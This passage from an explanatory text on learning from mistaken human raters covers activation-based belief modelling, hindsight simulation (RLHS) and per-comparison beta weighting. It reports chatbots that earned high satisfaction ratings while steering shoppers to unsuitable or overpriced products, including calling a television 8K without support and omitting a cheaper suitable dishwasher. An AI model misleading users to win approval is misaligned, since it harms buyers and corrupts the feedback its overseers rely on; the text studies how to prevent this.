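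Lang and Forré propose using the internal activations of a capable AI model as the features. A second version of that model would stand in for the rater, either prompted to think like a typical evaluator or taken from an earlier, less capable version. The learner would fit the weights using the second model's activations for what the rater saw, then apply them to the first model's activations for what happened. Lang and Forré have not tested this, and they warn that a model can imitate a person's mistake in its output while its activations still represent the truth, in which case the method would miss the false belief.

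A simpler version may work when the rater's only problem is missing information. During training, the reward model would receive only what she saw, so it could not link her approval to anything hidden from her. It would receive the full record only when scoring new behaviour.

### Showing raters the outcome first

A designer can also try to correct the rater's false belief before the rater answers. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) do this for beliefs about the future. A shopper may like a chatbot's advice but later regret the purchase. Their method, *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* (RLHS), simulates what the user would do after the conversation and how it would turn out, then shows the rater this outcome before asking which conversation was better. Showing a longer clip similarly leaves the rater less to forecast.

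In the main experiment, a chatbot helped shoppers choose among three products. Only the chatbot could see the products' features. Each shopper had one essential requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid.

Liang and colleagues trained chatbots on 10,000 comparisons made by a larger language model playing the shopper. When the shopper judged conversations immediately, one chatbot's average satisfaction rating rose to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its true utility fell to −0.71. When the shopper first learned whether the purchased product met the requirement and then judged, the rating was only 0.41 but the utility was 0.18. In one conversation, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback recommended a $1,010 television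 as 8K, although the listing did not specify its resolution. The chatbot trained on the later feedback recommended the cheapest set listed as 8K, at $1,438.

Two hundred people then shopped with one of two chatbots, each trained on a different kind of feedback. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after buyers found out whether the product met their requirement.

| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
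|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The initial ratings barely differed, so they could not be used to tell which chatbot was misleading people. True utility differed significantly (p = 4 × 10⁻⁸), which is good evidence that hindsight feedback produced a better chatbot for this task. Human feedback might not have produced the same two chatbots, because a language model supplied all the training feedback. In a separate check, though, that model's preference matched the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios tested.

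Hindsight helps raters only with the facts it reveals. In one failure, a shopper wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained chatbot said that the only suitable one cost $950 and did not mention another suitable one at $770. After buying the dishwasher, the shopper would learn that it had adjustable racks, but not that the cheaper one did too. Liang and colleagues also tried revealing all the product information, which aligned ratings with utility.

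The simulation also has to run long enough. Liang and colleagues show that stopping after N steps changes the difference in return between two policies by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards. If γ is 0.9 and these are one unit apart, the limit is about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50.

The simulator may also be wrong about consequences. Liang and colleagues argue that its errors are less dangerous than the rater's because it can predict outcomes without reading the chatbot's answer, so training doesn't reward the chatbot for distorting those predictions. When they replaced the large simulator with the small model they were training, utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. But a simulator that consistently gets the same consequence wrong will pass that error on to every rater. Shopping is easy to simulate because the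 listing usually shows whether a product is suitable, but the long-term effects of medical or financial advice are much harder.

### A separate beta for each comparison

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, neither model the rater's belief nor try to change it. They give each comparison its own β:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k (θ − D)))

D is a language model judge's estimate of the probability that a bias influenced the rater's choice. θ sets how high D must be before β drops sharply, and k sets how sharply it drops. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98 and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02. The judge assesses the chosen answer as well as the question, so a rater who avoids a common mistake keeps nearly full weight.

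Many of the biases that Horter and colleagues study are false beliefs about chance, such as the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one outcome makes the other more likely. They used questions with known answers and simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. On the larger of two question sets, the original language model was right 42.4% of the time. After training with β fixed at 1, it was right 1.8% of the time, and lower fixed values or random ones were no better. With a separate β for each comparison, it was right 67.6% of the time.

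The method gives biased choices less weight but doesn't correct the false beliefs behind them. Because β always stays above zero, a biased choice still counts in favour of the wrong answer. Suppose three raters choose the wrong answer and one chooses the right one. If the two answers start with equal scores, each choice raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other's, in proportion to that choice's β. The learner will favour the right answer only if the β of the correct choice is more than three times that of each wrong one. If all four raters share the false belief, no positive β will lead the learner to the right answer.

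Horter and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Accuracy was 82.7% when biased and unbiased choices were equally common, 67.6% when biased choices outnumbered unbiased ones three to one, and 53.5% at five to one. The method was always better than a fixed β, but it depended on some raters getting the answer right.

If a judge flagged Anna's detours, the learner would have to rely on the 4% of trips when her thumb slipped. Those trips would need more than 24 times the weight of the others before the learner preferred the edge path. It would then have the right preference for the wrong reason, and its strength would depend on the judge's weights. A learner that modelled her fear of falling could use the detours as evidence of how bad she thinks a fall would be.

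Discarding feedback can also change the result for reasons unrelated to false beliefs. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed raters who answered inconsistently, and the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistent raters may have no settled opinion, while a rater with a false belief can answer consistently.

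The judge also has to recognise the mistake. In Horter and colleagues' larger set, accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for each of the 21 biases that the judge detected at least 85% of the time. It rose by at most one point for the four biases that the judge detected little better than chance. A judge trained on human writing may share the most widespread false beliefs, which are also the ones on which the fewest raters will give a correct answer.
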